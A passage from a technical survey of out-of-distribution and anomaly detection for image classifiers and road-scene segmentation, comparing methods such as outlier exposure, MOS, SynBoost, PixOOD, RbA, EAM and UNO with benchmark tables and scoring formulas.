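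The effect of the Places outliers varied between datasets. On ImageNet-1K, they slightly improved detection of new classes, raising AUROC from 80.3 to 82.4 on the easy set and from 75.1 to 75.6 on the hard one. The largest losses were on birds, where AUROC on the easy set fell from 88.3 to 79.2. The bird network has fewer than 200 known classes, but they are all very similar, and training on scene photographs probably does little to help it tell one bird from another.

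Shen and colleagues used ImageNet-21K as the source of outliers for ImageNet-1K. Ordinary outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 81.6, compared with 76.7 for softmax confidence. The comparison favours outlier exposure because its network was more accurate, classifying 75.9% of the known images correctly, compared with 68.7% for the network trained without it. Mahalanobis++ did better than outlier exposure even though it used the weaker network and no outliers.

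The team's own method, RecOE, reached 91.1. It trains the network together with two subspaces, which are small sets of directions in the space of features. One subspace should reproduce the features of known images well, and the other those of outliers. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one, and $z$ is a feature vector after scaling and centring, the reconstruction error is

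$$E=\lVert z-UU^{\top}z\rVert^2.$$

An image looks anomalous if its error is large in the subspace for known images and small in the subspace for outliers, so the anomaly score is $E_{\text{known}}-E_{\text{outlier}}$.

RecOE's lead depends on the data. With 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as outliers, its AUROC was 80.8, below the 85.8 of ordinary outlier exposure, although it accepted fewer unknown images at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. ImageNet-21K covers many kinds of plants, and one of the main test sets consists of plants, so some test classes may have been among the training outliers.

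*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a language model to name possible outlier classes instead of collecting images of them, and tests this approach with ImageNet-1K as the known set.

### Sorting classes into groups

Huang and Li's method, MOS (minimum others score), needs no outside images. It divides the 1,000 ImageNet classes into eight broad groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and computes a separate softmax within each. Each group also has an "others" class. During training, a photograph of a dog is labeled with its breed in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven, so images from each group serve as outliers for the other groups.

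An unknown object should get a high probability for "others" in every group. The anomaly score is therefore the lowest of these probabilities,

$$s_{\text{MOS}}(x)=\min_k\,p^{k}_{\text{others}}(x),$$

where $k$ runs over the groups. This solves the problem of the ten dog breeds. The breeds still share the probability in the animal group, but "others" gets almost none of it, so the dog's anomaly score is close to zero.

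Hendrycks and colleagues proposed another method, KL matching, which records the average softmax output for each predicted class on validation images and measures how far a new output is from the closest average. If the model usually spreads a dog's probability over the same ten breeds, that spread then looks normal. In their own ImageNet-1K tests, KL matching had an AUROC of 88.7, slightly above MaxLogit's 87.2, but they preferred MaxLogit because it needs no extra data.

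Huang and Li compared several scores on four ImageNet-1K test sets. They did not include MaxLogit, but energy is closely related to it.

| Score | AUROC | Unknown images accepted | Minutes for 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.3 | 77.0% | 3.1 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 71.0% | 3.1 |
| KL matching | 83.8 | 54.3% | 20.6 |
| MOS | 90.1 | 40.0% | 3.2 |

MOS was almost as accurate on known classes as an ordinary softmax (75.16% versus 75.20%). When the number of known classes rose from 50 to 1,000, the share of unknown iNaturalist plant images wrongly accepted as known rose by less than 5 percentage points with MOS, but from 21.0% to 63.4% with softmax confidence. Even randomly chosen groups beat softmax confidence on three of the four test sets, so sensible groups explain only part of the gain.

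Zhang and colleagues could not confirm the advantage of MOS in OpenOOD v1.5. Its AUROC was 72.9 on the near group and 82.8 on the far group, below softmax confidence on both, and its accuracy on known classes was more than 3 points lower. They used a smaller network and mostly different test sets, so the results may depend on the setup. However, MOS's performance fell the least when they added restyled and corrupted images of known classes.

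### From 19 to 150 classes in segmentation

Pixel-level tests have used far fewer known classes. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, 2024) introduced ADE-OoD, a benchmark whose known classes are the 150 of ADE20K, a segmentation dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes. ADE-OoD has 111 real photographs with unknown objects such as kites, pizza cutters and disc golf baskets. The team chose photographs in which it was clear what belonged to the known classes and what did not.

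They also proposed a detector, DOoD, that uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise. The model is trained on the feature vectors of known classes. DOoD adds noise to a new vector and checks whether the model's estimate points in the right direction to remove it. A poor estimate suggests an unknown object. The model processes each vector separately so that it can't use neighbouring vectors to repair an anomalous one. The final score also includes the energy of the segmentation network's logits.

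The next table compares methods on RoadAnomaly, with 19 known classes, and on ADE-OoD, with 150. GMMSeg models the features of each class with several Gaussian distributions. Maskomaly, like RbA and Mask2Anomaly, builds on Mask2Former. The clustering method is the one from *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* that thresholds the largest logit. FPR95 is again the pixel-level metric.

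| Method | RoadAnomaly AP | RoadAnomaly FPR95 | ADE-OoD AP | ADE-OoD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOoD | 88.6 | 13.1 | 63.0 | 36.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.6 | 9.8 | 62.4 | 39.2 |
| Maskomaly | 80.8 | 12.0 | 28.2 | 82.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 79.7 | 13.5 | 18.2 | 86.5 |
| RbA | 78.5 | 11.8 | 66.8 | 82.4 |
| GMMSeg | 57.7 | 44.3 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| Clustering with largest logits | 50.0 | 61.6 | 48.8 | 69.4 |

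All three methods built on Mask2Former have an FPR95 above 80% on ADE-OoD, compared with 14% or less on RoadAnomaly. RbA has the best AP on ADE-OoD, so it ranks most unknown pixels well but misses some objects almost completely. Mask2Anomaly does worst, partly because it suppresses anomaly scores on background classes other than road, which works in street scenes but not in indoor scenes such as kitchens. DOoD and nearest neighbours, which examine features directly, have much lower false positive rates.

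The clustering method's AP hardly changes, but the method uses different settings for each benchmark, including the logit threshold and the share of low-logit pixels needed to mark a cluster as unknown. Even with identical settings, APs from different benchmarks would not be directly comparable.

ADE-OoD does not isolate the effect of having more classes, because the scenes, the unknown objects and the trained networks change along with the set of known classes. A cleaner experiment would keep the same test images and vary the number of known classes, as Huang and Li did for classifiers.

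The comparison also leaves out plain MaxLogit and most methods that use outlier exposure. Galesso and colleagues explain that outlier-exposure methods are difficult to evaluate because they need additional outlier data. For road scenes, COCO has plenty of images without any Cityscapes class. But the ADE20K classes include people, cars, chairs, tables and beds, so excluding every image with a known class would leave far fewer images and a narrower range of objects.

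## Can a model spot unknown objects by comparing the scene with what it expects?

Outlier exposure needs a collection of unfamiliar objects. Another family of methods learns only what normal scenes look like and flags whatever doesn't match. Some of these methods rebuild the image and flag the parts that differ from the original, which works only if the model reproduces familiar content well and unfamiliar content badly. Others flag internal network features that lie far from those of the training images.

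### Why a plain autoencoder fails on the street

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. If trained only on normal images, it should reproduce defects poorly. Related methods do well in factories. *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) lists an image-level AUROC of 98.0 for the reconstruction method DRAEM on MVTec AD, a set of product photographs, although DRAEM also trains on artificial defects. Factory cameras photograph the same product under controlled conditions, so there is little normal variation to learn.

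Streets vary far more. On StreetHazards, the autoencoder of Hendrycks and colleagues had an FPR95 of 91.7%, only slightly better than the 95% that random scores would give. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) offer a likely explanation in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*. They observed that autoencoders tend to learn general image compression and produce a slightly worse copy of any input. Such an autoencoder would reproduce a lost crate about as well as the road around it.

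Lis and colleagues also tested a small autoencoder that rebuilds only road texture, in patches of 8 × 8 pixels. In their example images it detected only the edges of obstacles, and it did much worse on roads that looked different from those in Cityscapes.

### Rebuilding the street from its labels

To prevent such copying, Lis and colleagues generate the new image from the label map alone. Their method, image resynthesis, has three steps:

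1. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to a known class. It might label a crate *road*.
2. A generator called pix2pixHD, trained on Cityscapes, turns the label map into a realistic street image. It paints road where the crate was.
3. A discrepancy network receives the original image, the generated image and the label map, and scores each pixel for a meaningful difference.

The discrepancy network compares the two images using features from VGG, a pretrained image classifier, at several resolutions. Subtracting one image from the other would not work because a label map contains no colours or textures, so a car that is red in one image may be blue in the other.

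The team trained the discrepancy network without any unknown objects. They took the correct label map of a street, gave randomly chosen objects a wrong class and generated an image from the altered map. They then trained the network to mark the pixels of the mislabelled objects. Because they changed only foreground objects, the network might have learned to flag every object. But in an example with several pedestrians, it flagged those that the segmentation network had mislabelled, and it flagged nothing when a better network labelled them correctly.

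Image resynthesis beat dropout, an ensemble and the road autoencoder on both the Lost and Found and RoadAnomaly datasets. A version that used the labels but not the generated image was less accurate but still competitive. Some of the method's success may therefore come from comparing the labels directly with the photograph.

The method makes two typical mistakes. It flags known things that look unusual, such as an odd fence or a dark sky, because the generator draws ordinary versions of them. It can also miss an unknown object that resembles its wrong label, such as an animal labelled *person* or a load of hay labelled *vegetation*. Lis and colleagues note that the label map still shows an obstacle in these cases.

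### Adding uncertainty maps

According to *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021), a segmentation network may give an unknown object a single wrong class, split it into fragments of several classes, or merge it with the background. Fragments make the comparison in resynthesis unreliable, because the generator cannot draw anything sensible from them. Uncertainty scores, by contrast, can detect the fragments but miss objects that the network confidently mislabels.

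Their method, SynBoost, combines the two approaches by giving the discrepancy network three extra maps. One is the softmax entropy. Another is the softmax distance,

$$D=1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)},$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two highest class probabilities at a pixel. If two classes have 50% each, $D$ is 1. If the top class has 99% and the next 0.5%, $D$ is 0.015. The third map, the perceptual difference, measures how far apart the VGG features of the original and generated images are. SynBoost also averages these maps with the network's output to produce the final score.

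In addition to the swapped labels, the team trained on void regions of Cityscapes as examples of anomalies, using the label maps that the segmentation network predicted there. Shoeb and colleagues list SynBoost as a method without outlier data, but Di Biase and colleagues acknowledge that the void regions are outlier data.

The table shows how each change affected results on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images. The figures are percentages averaged over five training runs.

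| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Resynthesis with the same segmentation network and generator | 6 | 48 |
| SynBoost's discrepancy network, swapped labels only | 15 | 63 |
| With void regions in training | 39 | 64 |
| With uncertainty maps as inputs | 58 | 66 |
| With uncertainty maps averaged into the final score | 55 | 40 |

The AP of the SynBoost versions had a standard deviation of 5 to 9 points across runs, so the small drop in the last row means little. The void regions contributed at least as much to AP as the uncertainty maps did. This is surprising, since training a classifier directly on void regions worked badly on road obstacles. Perhaps void regions are more useful for learning to recognize mismatches than for learning to recognize unknown objects.

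### Erasing and refilling the road

Road inpainting, which Lis and other researchers proposed in 2020, redraws patches of the road instead of the whole street. It erases a patch and fills the gap using the surrounding road texture, which tends to remove any obstacle inside the patch. A discrepancy network then compares the original patch with the refilled one. The method applies only to the road, so Chan and colleagues tested it on the obstacle track but not on RoadAnomaly21.

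Vojíř and other researchers developed two more road methods. JSRNet (2021) learns to reconstruct road surface from a compressed code and combines the reconstruction error with the output of the segmentation network. DaCUP (2023) also learns what road looks like, and compares each area with other road in the same image. It then uses inpainting to discard false alarms, since a harmless patch of road, unlike a lost crate, can usually be predicted from its surroundings.

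The figures for the first three methods are from Chan and colleagues' 2021 tests, and those for JSRNet and DaCUP are from Shoeb and colleagues' 2025 survey. All are percentages, and "Lost and Found" means the cleaned test set.

| Method | Obstacle track AP | Obstacle track FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image resynthesis (2019) | 37.2 | 4.7 | 57.1 | 8.8 |
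| Road inpainting (2020) | 52.6 | 47.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 |
| SynBoost (2021) | 70.3 | 3.1 | 81.8 | 4.6 |
| JSRNet (2021) | 28.1 | 28.9 | 74.2 | 6.6 |
| DaCUP (2023) | 81.5 | 1.1 | 81.4 | 7.4 |

JSRNet's AP is 46 points lower on the obstacle track than on Lost and Found, while DaCUP's is the same on both. The roads in Lost and Found resemble those in Cityscapes, but many in the obstacle track do not. Comparing an area with other parts of the road in the same image probably helps on gravel or wet brick, which the training images lack.

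Inpainting has a poor FPR95 but finds many obstacles. At the most lenient overlap threshold, it found 309 of the 388 obstacles on the obstacle track, while SynBoost found 255. However, it also produced 580 false components, compared with SynBoost's 352. One possible cause of the high FPR95 is that some obstacles extend beyond the erased patch, so the model may fill the gap with more of the obstacle.

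JSRNet and DaCUP only distinguish road from everything else, so they label a house as an anomaly. On RoadAnomaly, JSRNet has an AP of 94.4 within the road region and 19.3 over the full image, according to Vojíř and colleagues. Galesso and colleagues list the 94.4 beside other methods' full-image results, which makes JSRNet look like the best method on that dataset.

Even on full street scenes, adding uncertainty to resynthesis did not help much. On RoadAnomaly21, SynBoost raised AP only from 52.3 to 56.4, but it also raised FPR95 from 25.9% to 61.9%.

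### Comparing features instead of pictures

A method that models features does not need to generate a realistic image of the street. The normalizing flow from Fishyscapes was an early example, but it failed on unfamiliar road surfaces. Later methods use features from much stronger pretrained networks.

PixOOD, which Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024) first presented at a conference, trains without outliers and works as follows:

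1. DINOv2, whose weights stay fixed, converts each patch of 14 × 14 pixels into a vector $x$ of 1,024 numbers.
2. For each known class, PixOOD stores up to 1,000 representative vectors $c_k$ from the training images. A single average would be a poor summary of a class such as *car*, because a wheel looks nothing like a windscreen.
3. A new patch gets two values for the class, which are its distance to the nearest stored vector, $d=\min_k\lVert x-c_k\rVert$, and the logit $l$ from a small classifier.
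4. The pair $z=(l,d)$ is a point on a plane. PixOOD fits a normal distribution to the points from known training data and assumes a very broad one for unknown objects. It then computes the likelihood ratio
$$r(z)=\frac{p(z\mid\text{known})}{p(z\mid\text{unknown})}.$$
5. The anomaly score is $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of known data with a ratio no higher than $r(z)$.

The last step ties the threshold to an expected false alarm rate. Flagging every pixel that scores above 0.99 should produce false alarms on about 1% of normal pixels if the new road resembles the training data.

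Vojíř and colleagues tested how much combining the distance and the logit helps on three sets of road images. With DINOv2 features, the average AP was 73.9 for softmax confidence alone, 81.1 for the distance alone, and 94.8 for the full method. Replacing the stored vectors with one average per class lowered the full method's score to 88.1. Their new algorithm for choosing the stored vectors mattered less. With 200 vectors per class, it was only about one point better than a version of k-means, a standard clustering method.

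PixOOD has an AP of 88.9 and an FPR95 of 0.3% on the obstacle track. On the cleaned Lost and Found images, its AP is 85.1 and its FPR95 is 4.5%. It beats maximised entropy on both datasets without using proxy outliers. PixOOD ranks first by AP on Lost and Found in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, but the survey omits the flow-based method NFlowJS, for which Vojíř and colleagues report an AP of 89.3.

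These results come from a version that treats only road and pavement as normal, which suits a test confined to the road. The team's unified version, which treats all 19 classes as normal, has an AP of 82.6 on the obstacle track and 64.2 on Lost and Found. A car would need something like the unified version to find unknown objects across the whole scene. On RoadAnomaly21, that version has an AP of 86.0, about the same as maximised entropy, but a higher FPR95 (25.0% against 15.0%).

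PixOOD scores each patch separately, so it may leave holes in a large object or draw its outline badly. On Lost and Found, PixOOD has a higher AP than DaCUP but a lower component F1 (44.4 compared with 51.1). It also flags unfamiliar versions of known things, such as a convertible with its roof down.

DOoD, the diffusion-based detector that Galesso and colleagues also tested with 150 known classes, compares the noise $\epsilon$ added to a feature vector with a model's estimate of it. Its score at one noise level is

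$$e=-\frac{\hat\epsilon\cdot\epsilon}{\lVert\hat\epsilon\rVert\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert},$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the estimate. The score is −1 if the estimate points in exactly the right direction and 0 if it is perpendicular. DOoD combines the scores from 25 noise levels, which it can compute in parallel.

Galesso and colleagues found that a model given too much context has the same problem as the autoencoder. They replaced their model with a U-Net, the usual network for diffusion, which can use neighbouring feature vectors. The U-Net repaired the inside of unknown objects so well that often only their borders scored high, and AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 84.7 to 67.3. They also tested ordinary reconstruction error on the feature vectors. Its AP was 84.6 at the best noise level, close to the directional score's 86.7, but only 52.5 at the lowest noise level. Reconstruction is also slower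 because it has to remove the noise in successive steps.

DOoD's AP is 64.3 on the obstacle track and 79.5 on the cleaned Lost and Found images, with FPR95 at 2.6% and 3.7%. Its component F1 is only 24.1 on the obstacle track and 30.5 on Lost and Found. Galesso and colleagues attribute its trouble with small obstacles to the coarse feature maps. On RoadAnomaly21, where the objects are much larger, its AP is 90.8.

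### Speed and the first segmentation

Most of these methods leave the segmentation network unchanged, so it loses no accuracy on known classes. But the network's mistakes carry over into the resynthesized image. When Di Biase and colleagues rebuilt the 2019 method with a better segmentation network and generator, its AUROC on Lost and Found rose from 0.82 to 0.93. Even then, its AP was only 5.7 on the hidden Fishyscapes images from the same recordings, compared with 43.2 for SynBoost.

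SynBoost takes about 1.5 seconds per image on an older graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres. Segmentation takes 1.26 seconds, and generating and comparing the images takes about a quarter of a second. A faster segmentation network and generator cut the total to 0.175 seconds, or 2.4 metres of travel. In a single comparison on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, this lighter version had an AP of 36.0, compared with 55.1 for the full one. The mIoU on Cityscapes also fell, from 83.5% to 70.6%.

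PixOOD does not need a label map, but it is slower still. Even on a more powerful card, it takes about 4.7 seconds to process an image of roughly 2000 × 1000 pixels, during which a car at the same speed travels 65 metres. It uses much of that time to enlarge the feature maps so that it can find small objects. Without the enlargement, it takes 1.2 seconds, but average AP on the three sets of road images falls from 94.8 to 92.1.

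## What changes when a network labels whole regions instead of single pixels?

Mask-based networks first divide the image into regions and then classify each region as a whole, whereas PixOOD scores each patch on its own. Most mask-based anomaly detectors build on Mask2Former, which Cheng, Misra and colleagues designed for ordinary segmentation (*Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation*, 2021).

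### How Mask2Former labels an image

Mask2Former has an encoder that extracts features from the image, a pixel decoder that turns them into a detailed feature map, and a transformer decoder that works with a fixed number of queries, usually 100. A query is a vector that the network learns during training and updates for each new image. It has two outputs:

- a probability for each of the $K$ known classes and for an additional "no object" class
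- a mask, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs to the query's region

During training, an algorithm matches each true region with the query that fits it best. That query is trained to predict the region's class and outline, and the leftover queries are trained to predict "no object". In each layer of the transformer decoder, a query attends only to features inside the mask it predicted in the previous layer. Cheng and colleagues found that this masked attention sped up training and improved accuracy.

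To label a pixel, the network combines all the queries. If $P_n(k)$ is the probability that query $n$ gives to class $k$, and $m_n(z)$ is its mask value at pixel $z$, the score for class $k$ is

$$L_k(z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}P_n(k)\,m_n(z),$$

and the pixel gets the known class with the highest score. The "no object" probability does not enter the comparison.

Suppose there are only three queries:

| Query | Class probabilities | Mask value on open road | Mask value where a car meets the road | Mask value on a crate |
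|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% road, 2% no object | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| B | 97% car, 3% no object | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| C | 4% truck, 96% no object | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

On the crate, the scores are 0.05 for road, 0.04 for truck and 0.02 for car, so the network still labels it *road*. But the scores add up to only about 0.1, compared with 0.98 on the open road. A per-pixel softmax cannot show this difference because its scores always add up to 1, and the usual training does not constrain the overall level of the logits. Mask2Former's training does constrain the mask values, because it penalises a mask for covering pixels outside its region.

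### Scoring pixels that no class claims

RbA, short for "rejected by all", adds up the scores of all known classes and reverses the sign:

$$s_{\text{RbA}}(z)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tanh L_k(z).$$

The tanh function keeps each term below one. EAM, from Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023), in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation*, instead takes the highest known-class probability of each query before combining the queries:

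$$s_{\text{EAM}}(z)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}m_n(z)\,\max_{k\leq K}P_n(k).$$

In the example, the two scores compare with MaxLogit as follows:

| Score | Open road | Edge of the car | Crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | −0.97 | −0.49 | −0.05 |
| RbA | −0.76 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| EAM | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.10 |

MaxLogit, RbA and EAM all give the crate the highest anomaly score. MaxLogit also gives a raised score at the edge of the car, but RbA and EAM don't, since they count both queries.

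RbA assumes that each known class has its own largely independent detector inside the network. To test this, *RbA* switched off every query except the one specialised in a given class. Segmentation hardly changed for most classes but got worse for rare ones such as train, truck and bus, which apparently depend on several queries.

The scoring formula matters less than the network. Without outlier training, switching from MaxLogit to RbA on Mask2Former raised AP from 77.3 to 78.5 on RoadAnomaly and from 58.5 to 61.0 on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images. FPR95 improved more, falling from 16.9% to 11.8% and from 22.1% to 10.6%, respectively. Grcić and colleagues saw the same pattern on the Fishyscapes images, where replacing MaxLogit with EAM raised AP by less than a point but lowered FPR95 from 28.0% to 20.5%. The comparison table in *RbA* overstates the formula's effect because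 it compares MaxLogit without outlier training to RbA with it.

### Using the region around the unknown object

RbA and EAM measure how little evidence there is for known classes. In the example, query C also outlines the crate, but neither score uses that outline. In *Maskomaly*, Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023) found that some Mask2Former queries regularly outline unknown objects even though the network was never trained on any. Ordinary segmentation discards these masks as "no object".

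Maskomaly combines a rejection score with an acceptance score:

$$s(z)=0.6\,\min_{n\in\mathcal{I}}\Big(1-m_n(z)\max_{k\leq K}P_n(k)\Big)+0.4\,\max_{n\in\mathcal{A}}\,m_n(z)\,P_n(\text{no object}).$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ contains the queries that predict a known class, and $\mathcal{A}$ contains the queries that tend to outline anomalies. With queries A and B in $\mathcal{I}$ and query C in $\mathcal{A}$, the crate scores 0.92 and the open road scores 0.02. A further step lowers the score where two known masks overlap.

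The method needs no training, but choosing $\mathcal{A}$ requires labelled anomalies. Ackermann and Sakaridis used the ten validation images of SegmentMeIfYouCan for this. According to Yan and Elger, the original program lists four fixed query numbers, which would presumably be wrong for a newly trained network.

On RoadAnomaly, acceptance alone had an AP of 46.0 and rejection alone 45.3. Combining them and adding the border step gave 63.2. Also treating certain masks that cover ambiguous ground as known raised AP to 70.9. Later papers often quote 80.8 for Maskomaly on this dataset, as does the comparison with ADE-OoD above, but that figure comes from using the test images to choose the number of anomaly masks.

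UNO trains the network to recognise such regions. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, added one more class to Mask2Former and taught it with objects pasted into street scenes. They call its probability negative objectness. The score adds it to the network's uncertainty about the known classes:

$$s_{\text{UNO}}(z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}m_n(z)\left(P_n(\text{outlier})-\max_{k\leq K}P_n(k)\right).$$

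If query C gave 90% to the outlier class, 4% to truck and 6% to "no object", the crate would score about 0.71, while the open road would stay near −0.97.

The two parts of the score produce different errors. In Delić and colleagues' examples, uncertainty causes false alarms at borders, while negative objectness flags some known objects. On RoadAnomaly, uncertainty alone had an AP of 66.2, negative objectness alone 80.4, and the full score 88.5.

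Another experiment tested whether negative objectness works only for the kind of outlier used in training. The team trained a network with cut-outs of the sea as its only outliers, then pasted chairs into Cityscapes images. Negative objectness detected the chairs with an AP of 76.2, and the full score reached 82.3, compared with 11.9 for the uncertainty score of an ordinary Mask2Former. The new class responds to more than the sea, although it may partly be detecting traces of pasting, since both the sea cut-outs and the chairs were pasted.

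### Results with and without proxy outliers

The detectors also differ in what they learn from pasted objects. RbA lowers the known-class scores on them, using the loss

$$\sum_{z\in\text{outliers}}\max\big(0,\;5-s_{\text{RbA}}(z)\big)^2.$$

Since $s_{\text{RbA}}$ can never exceed zero, the loss keeps pushing the scores down as long as any known class has some support. Training changes only 0.21% of the network's parameters and uses objects from 300 COCO images. The mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 82.25% to 82.20%, whereas training the same parts of the network with PEBAL lowered it to 75.3%. Shoeb and colleagues measured a 2.5-point drop with RbA's training, so the drop may not stay near zero in other setups.

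EAM needs no new loss because it labels the pasted objects void, and the mask loss penalises every query whose mask covers them. A per-pixel network could not learn from this label because its loss skips void pixels.

*Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) uses contrastive training to separate the anomaly scores of pasted objects from those of known classes by a margin. It also changes the masked attention so that the network attends to the background of each mask as well as its foreground. A final step filters out false alarms by distinguishing countable objects ("things") from surfaces such as sky and vegetation ("stuff"). This step treats every surface except road as normal, an assumption that failed indoors on ADE-OoD.

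The table compares the detectors on both tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan. The obstacle-track figures with outliers, and RbA's figure without them, come from Shoeb and colleagues. The rest come from the methods' papers and from Delić and colleagues' comparison. UNO's results without proxy outliers use artificial patches generated by a normalizing flow trained only on street images.

| Method | Obstacle track AP, without | Obstacle track AP, with | RoadAnomaly21 AP, without | RoadAnomaly21 AP, with | Obstacle track component F1, with |
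|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 87.85 | 95.12 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 57.44 |
| EAM | 66.9 | 92.87 | 76.3 | 93.8 | 75.58 |
| Mask2Anomaly | – | 93.22 | – | 88.7 | 68.15 |
| UNO | 89.0 | 93.19 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 77.65 |
| Maskomaly | – | – | 93.4 | – | – |

Without proxy outliers, RbA and UNO do well and both beat maximised entropy, which trains with them, on the obstacle track. In the survey's results, adding proxy outliers raises RbA's AP on that track by about 7 points. *RbA* reports a gain of about 4 points, to 91.8, so the survey probably used a later entry.

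EAM appears to gain the most from training with outliers, improving by 26 points, but part of that gain may come from more varied street images. The version without outliers was trained only on Cityscapes, while the version with them was also trained on Mapillary Vistas, a more varied dataset.

The outliers do not always need to be foreign objects. When Grcić and colleagues pasted square patches from other street images instead of ADE20K objects, EAM's AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images was 77.0, close to the 81.5 with objects. UNO depended more on the source. On the same images, its AP was 67.2 and its FPR95 was 62.5% with street patches, compared with 81.8 and 1.3% with ADE20K objects.

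### Why there are fewer scattered false alarms

A per-pixel network classifies each pixel separately, so a stain or a change of texture on the road can produce a small region falsely marked as anomalous. Mask2Former makes one class decision for the whole road region, so a stained patch gets a low anomaly score as long as the road mask includes it. Sharing a decision across a region also helps with unknown objects, because an object's pixels tend to rise above the anomaly threshold together instead of in fragments.

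The component measures mostly agree. On the obstacle track, mean component precision is 76.5 for EAM, 75.4 for Mask2Anomaly and 72.2 for UNO, compared with 62.6 for maximised entropy and 50.1 for DenseHybrid. RbA is an exception at 59.1, which helps explain why it leads by AP but not by component F1. RbA uses a smaller encoder than EAM and UNO, but no experiment shows whether this causes its lower precision.

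Regions alone are not enough to get a high component F1. Without proxy outliers, the region-based RbA scores 50.4, almost the same as the 50.8 of PixOOD, which has no region masks. LR has the highest F1 in the survey and takes its regions from Segment Anything, so the regions do not have to come from Mask2Former.

False alarms can also cover a whole region. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows Mask2Anomaly flagging sky and vegetation. The paper uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to suppress such errors.

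### Unknown objects inside known regions

Giving a whole region one label also makes some mistakes worse. If the road mask covers a crate, or a query outlines a tractor and confidently classifies it as a truck, the entire object gets a low anomaly score. Ackermann and Sakaridis found that more than half of the anomalous pixels in Fishyscapes Lost and Found lay inside the mask of a known class.

*RbA* gives examples of failures on objects that resemble known classes. Tractors and boats look like known vehicles, distant animals look like pedestrians, and the network confidently labels a toy car on the road as a real one. The label *car* is arguably right for the toy, but it would imply the wrong distance, because a car that looks small in an image is usually a real one far away.

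These errors affect FPR95 far more than AP. EAM without proxy outliers has an AP of 76.3 on RoadAnomaly21 but an FPR95 of 93.9%. Its false positive rate is only 20% at 90% recall. A few confidently misclassified objects could produce this pattern.

Proxy outliers reduce the problem but do not always remove it. On the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, EAM with outliers still has an FPR95 of 39.2%, compared with 6.2% for DenseHybrid, which classifies single pixels. UNO does better than both, at 2.7%.

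Other objects get no region of their own. RbA and EAM can still detect them if the surrounding road mask leaves a gap, because every known-class score is then low. UNO's outlier class cannot help detect them, since it acts only through a query's mask. The object's score stays near zero, above ordinary road but below an object with its own region. A threshold chosen for objects with their own regions could therefore miss it.

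Spare queries seem to help with anomaly segmentation. When Grcić and colleagues cut the number of queries from 100 to 19, one per known class, EAM's AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images fell from 52.0 to 33.5, while mIoU on Cityscapes fell by less than a point.

On the cleaned Lost and Found images, RbA has an AP of 79.25 and an FPR95 of 22.57%, compared with 95.12 and 0.08% on the obstacle track. The drop is surprising because the roads in Lost and Found look more like those in Cityscapes than the obstacle track's roads do. RbA ranks seventh in the survey by AP but second by component F1, with 59.31, so it outlines many obstacles well and misses some almost completely. Obstacles inside the road mask are a plausible cause, given Ackermann and Sakaridis's finding on images from the same recordings. The survey has no Lost and Found results for EAM, Mask2Anomaly or UNO, so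 it can't be used to check whether they have the same weakness.

### How much of the gain comes from the encoder?

Most mask-based detectors use a Swin transformer as their encoder, while many of the older methods they outperform use convolutional networks. *RbA* changed only the encoder. Each cell gives AP without proxy outliers, then with them.

| Encoder | Type | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation |
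|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-38 | Convolutional | 21.6 / 52.0 | 24.8 / 44.6 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 38.1 / 61.9 | 30.1 / 47.1 |
| MViT | Transformer | 57.2 / 73.1 | 47.8 / 63.7 |
| MixT | Transformer | 65.7 / 78.1 | 40.3 / 51.3 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 78.5 / 85.4 | 61.0 / 70.8 |

Without proxy outliers, replacing ResNet-101 with Swin-B doubles RbA's AP on both datasets. With ResNet-101, RbA would not clearly outperform the better per-pixel methods.

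Grcić and colleagues tested the opposite change, keeping the encoder but replacing the region masks with ordinary per-pixel classification. The table gives AP on the Fishyscapes validation images for models trained without proxy outliers.

| Encoder | Lost and Found, per pixel | Lost and Found, regions | Static, per pixel | Static, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 | 20.8 | 9.0 | 36.7 |
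| ConvNeXt-L | – | 31.5 | – | 76.3 |
| Swin-L | 2.5 | 52.0 | 11.5 | 87.3 |

In this test, the better encoder helped very little on its own, and labeling regions helped much more when combined with it. Accuracy on the known classes does not explain the difference, because the two Swin-L networks had nearly the same mIoU (83.2% and 83.5%). The gap was smaller on RoadAnomaly, where the objects are larger, with scores of 49.3 for labeling pixels and 66.7 for labeling regions.

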